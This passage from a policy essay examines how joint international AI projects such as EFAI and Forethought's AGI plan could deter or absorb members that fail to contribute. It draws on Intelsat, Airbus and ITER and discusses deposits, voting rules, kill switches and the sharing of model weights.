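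Members may also disagree about whether to cut off a defaulter. The *Blueprint* argues that several governments running a project together would find it harder to withhold technology from the rest of the world, because their interests differ. It presents this as an advantage, but the same differences could protect a defaulter that has allies among the members.

An open laboratory such as EFAI could not withhold the model from a defaulter, but it could take away the defaulter's vote on research priorities or its researchers' time on the shared computers. That would have some effect, since governments want their scientists to benefit, but it would punish scientists for a decision by their finance ministry. EFAI could also give paying members its results six months early, but making everyone else wait would undermine its commitment to open science.

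*CERN for AI*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends openness "where responsible", security "where necessary", and a way to share benefits among participants. A laboratory that followed this advice could publish its papers and keep its strongest models for members. If EFAI wants to publish everything, it should rely on deposits, which protect against shortfalls just as well when the results are public.

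### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers Intelsat as an alternative to the usual comparisons with CERN and the Manhattan Project. It argues that AGI, like Intelsat's satellites, would have mainly commercial uses.

Governments set up Intelsat under temporary agreements in August 1964, when Comsat, an American company, held 61% of it. The governments signed a permanent treaty in Washington on 20 August 1971, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each country chose a body, usually its telephone authority, to invest on its behalf. Under the operating agreement, published by the Cypriot legal database CyLaw, the board decided how much capital Intelsat needed, and the investors supplied it. Investors also paid for the satellite capacity they used,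 just as other customers did.

Intelsat used its members' money to buy satellites from manufacturers, so no member had to build part of one. Members' shares of the investment roughly followed their shares of use. If a country's share of the traffic grew from 5% to 8%, its investment grew too, and it compensated the members whose shares had fallen. A member could ask for a smaller investment share than its use implied. Free-riding was difficult because a country that invested little still had to pay for its calls.

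Intelsat's treaty also had the kind of automatic penalty that ITER's lacks. An investor more than three months late with a capital payment lost its rights, with no vote needed. This rule was easier to apply than a similar rule for parts would have been, because a bank statement shows whether an investor has paid.

The arrangement had political drawbacks. Much of the work went to American manufacturers, and other governments initially had little say because Comsat held most of the votes. The permanent treaty capped any one board member's vote at 40%, and Comsat's share fell as other countries used the satellites more.

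Intelsat had an income almost at once, because its first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, less than eight months after the founding agreements. A joint project that sold access to a frontier model could similarly charge members for use and adjust their shares each year. But it would have to pay for the training run before anyone knew which members would use the model most. Intelsat dealt with its own uncertainty about use by basing the first shares on forecasts of telephone traffic. Use would be a poor basis for dividing EFAI's costs, because EFAI plans to do open research rather than sell a service.

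### Airbus

Airbus is another of the *Blueprint*'s precedents, and its early history resembles in-kind contribution more closely. In 1969 the British government withdrew from the planned A300 airliner. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed as a subcontractor, so the partners kept the factory they needed. The company invested its own money and received a loan from West Germany. If a government left a joint AI project, the others might similarly hire its supercomputing centre directly.

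A French and a German company founded the Airbus consortium in December 1970 with equal shares, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Each company built large sections of the aircraft in its own factories and sent them for final assembly, mostly in Toulouse. The companies both owned the consortium and supplied it, so each wanted a high price for its own sections and low prices for everybody else's. They also kept their costs secret from one another, which made it hard to know what an aircraft cost to build. ITER has the same difficulty, although its members receive credit instead of payment.

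Airbus became a single company in 2001, but disputes over national shares continued. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of the same design software for the A380, and the wiring made in Germany did not fit, which contributed to a delay of about two years. In February 2007 Airbus postponed announcing a restructuring plan because its owners could not agree on how to divide the work on the next airliner, the A350.

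Airbus still became one of the world's two main makers of large airliners, so a project can succeed with national work shares. Its partners were under pressure from customers, because they all lost sales when an aircraft was late. A government laboratory would not have this pressure. If it gave one country the data, another the main training run and a third the later training, it would also risk a problem like the one Airbus had with its wiring. Intelsat's method of buying what it needed is simpler, and a joint AI project would have less reason to avoid it, because most of the money for chips will go to American companies in any case.

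### How well would current plans cope?

The *Blueprint* has no rule for a member that fails to deliver, and it does not set a minimum cash share or require acceptance tests. These gaps are understandable in a short memo that leaves most choices to the founders, who would need to fill them before relying on any member's chips. The memo does suggest that the project could start on rented computing power, which would also help to cover a missing site.

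Forethought's plan for an AGI project discourages shortfalls because a country that invests less gets fewer votes and a smaller share of the profits. The project would also sell some of the equity in stages to fund successive training runs, so it could see who was paying before it started the next run. But the plan's draft treaty also lets members contribute services or products, without rules for valuing or testing them. Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which had a stronger rule because it suspended late payers automatically.

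The €800 million from private partners gives EFAI something close to a cash core. If the public computing time is worth €2 an hour, that money makes up about 44% of the combined value of the two. EFAI can put damages for late payment into its contracts with these partners, as NASA did with Boeing. The governments' computing time is much less certain because they have yet to decide how much each will provide, according to Paperjam.

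Protection against shortfalls will depend largely on the statutes of the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) that EFAI plans to set up. A European Union decision of December 2022 sets the rules for these consortia. Only countries that make a financial or non-financial contribution can be voting members, while others can join as observers. The statutes must cover members' obligations, voting rights and the ownership of intellectual property. The decision sets no penalty for a country that fails to deliver a promised contribution, but the founders could write one into the statutes.

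EFAI's members would have some advantages over ITER's. If they disagreed, a court could hear the case, so a defaulter could not avoid a ruling just by refusing arbitration. The law of the country where EFAI has its seat would determine which court, unless EU law gave the case to the EU's court. The members could also amend the rules on contributions, and the Commission would have 60 days to object. The statutes should let members make these amendments without the defaulter's agreement.

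The EU's rules on debt are less helpful. A member is liable for the consortium's debts only up to the contributions it has provided, unless the statutes set a higher limit. If EFAI rented chips to replace a missing contribution and could not pay the bill, the member that had contributed the least would have the lowest limit on its liability. Fixing each member's liability at the value of its promised hours would correct this.

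EFAI's founders have little time to settle these matters. In a comparable case, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands applied on 8 July 2025 to set up a consortium for shared digital tools, and the Commission approved it 16 weeks later, on 29 October, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025). At that pace, EFAI would have to apply by early March 2027 to open by the end of June, although the Élysée says the Commission has promised to move faster.

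Another rule in the earlier consortium's statutes is worth copying for EFAI. If the members close the consortium, they will divide whatever remains after its debts are paid in proportion to each member's total contributions. A country that stopped contributing to a similar AI consortium would therefore get a smaller share of any remaining chips or money.

### What if the largest member defaults?

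Deposits work when one of seven equal members fails to contribute, but they would not work in Forethought's project, where the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. To replace the American money, those eight would have to pay about four and a half times as much as they had planned. Forethought expects the largest training runs to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The American share of such a run would be $520 billion, which is more than any government would leave in a deposit account.

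The other countries could not outvote the United States either, since they would have at most 48% of the votes and would need two-thirds to enforce the treaty. The United States could even reach two-thirds alone, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought all 23% of the equity on sale and the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Forethought's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the voting rule in its draft treaty omits this requirement. The smaller founders should insist on adding it.

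Forethought is more worried that the United States, which would host half of the data centres, might take over the project once it had built AGI. The plan would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

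Both measures have practical weaknesses. A government that controls the building might disconnect the switch. Chips that stop working unless several founders regularly renew their permission would be safer, but engineers would have to build this into the hardware and prevent the host from removing it. Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use, because the chips need access to the weights to run the model. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible".

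Shared switches also give founders a new way to hold up the project. If any founder could use one alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be almost 9% a year. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce this risk while still letting the smaller members stop an American takeover.

Neither measure would make the United States pay its share. The other founders could protect themselves better by paying in instalments. Each quarter, every founder would put its money into an account, and the project could spend it only after everyone had paid. If the United States stopped paying, the others would get that quarter's money back and lose only what they had already spent. The project might still collapse, because no financial rule can replace the half of the money and half of the sites that the United States provides.

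### Objections

Strict terms might drive governments away. Deposits would deter countries with uncertain budgets as well as those that intended to free-ride, and the project might need both. One possible compromise is to let each country make a small firm promise and a larger conditional one. Only the firm promise would require a deposit and earn the country votes, and engineers would plan the training run around the firm promises alone. The project might look less impressive at its launch, but its members would know which contributions they could count on. If a country refused even a small deposit, the others would learn that it may not deliver while they could still find a replacement.

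Poorer states would find it harder to provide cash. They could take smaller shares, as Intelsat allowed, or use a bank guarantee instead of a deposit. If a bank charged 1% a year, a $43 million guarantee would cost $430,000 a year. Governments that banks distrust could not use this option, and richer members would have to decide whether they wanted such a government in the project enough to cover the risk themselves.

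Private laboratories would not wait for governments to negotiate these rules. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an essay on an earlier version of the European plan, the laboratory was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. MLex reported that February that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The launch came at least eight months late. According to the essay, the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, a rate at which it would more than double in eight months. The essay recommends moving away from decisions by consensus. Automatic rules would speed up the project once it was running, but negotiating seven of them could delay the start. If the founders have time to negotiate only a few, deposits and the right to spend them without a vote would do the most to keep the project going.

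The security objection is the hardest to answer. ITER shares its results with all seven members, including Russia, but a vacuum vessel wouldn't help any of them win a war. A frontier model could help a government carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. A commenter on an online-forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable.

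If a partner in a fusion project becomes hostile, the others mainly lose the parts it was supplying, but a hostile partner in an AI project may leave with the model, which would be a bigger problem than its missing chips. A government might also contribute everything on time to get close enough to copy the weights. Rules about late contributions would not stop it, so the partners would need to choose members they trusted and restrict who could access the weights, even if that meant turning down useful computing power.

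EFAI faces less of this risk as long as it publishes its work and avoids the most dangerous capabilities. Its members are also all in the EU, although they may disagree about what is safe to publish. The *Blueprint*'s project would be more exposed because it aims for frontier models, and Forethought's would be the most exposed.

Money can cover a shortfall more easily in AI than in fusion. A $43 million deposit could make up for a missing member of EFAI, but the same sum would not have sped up delivery of ITER's last vessel sector to France.
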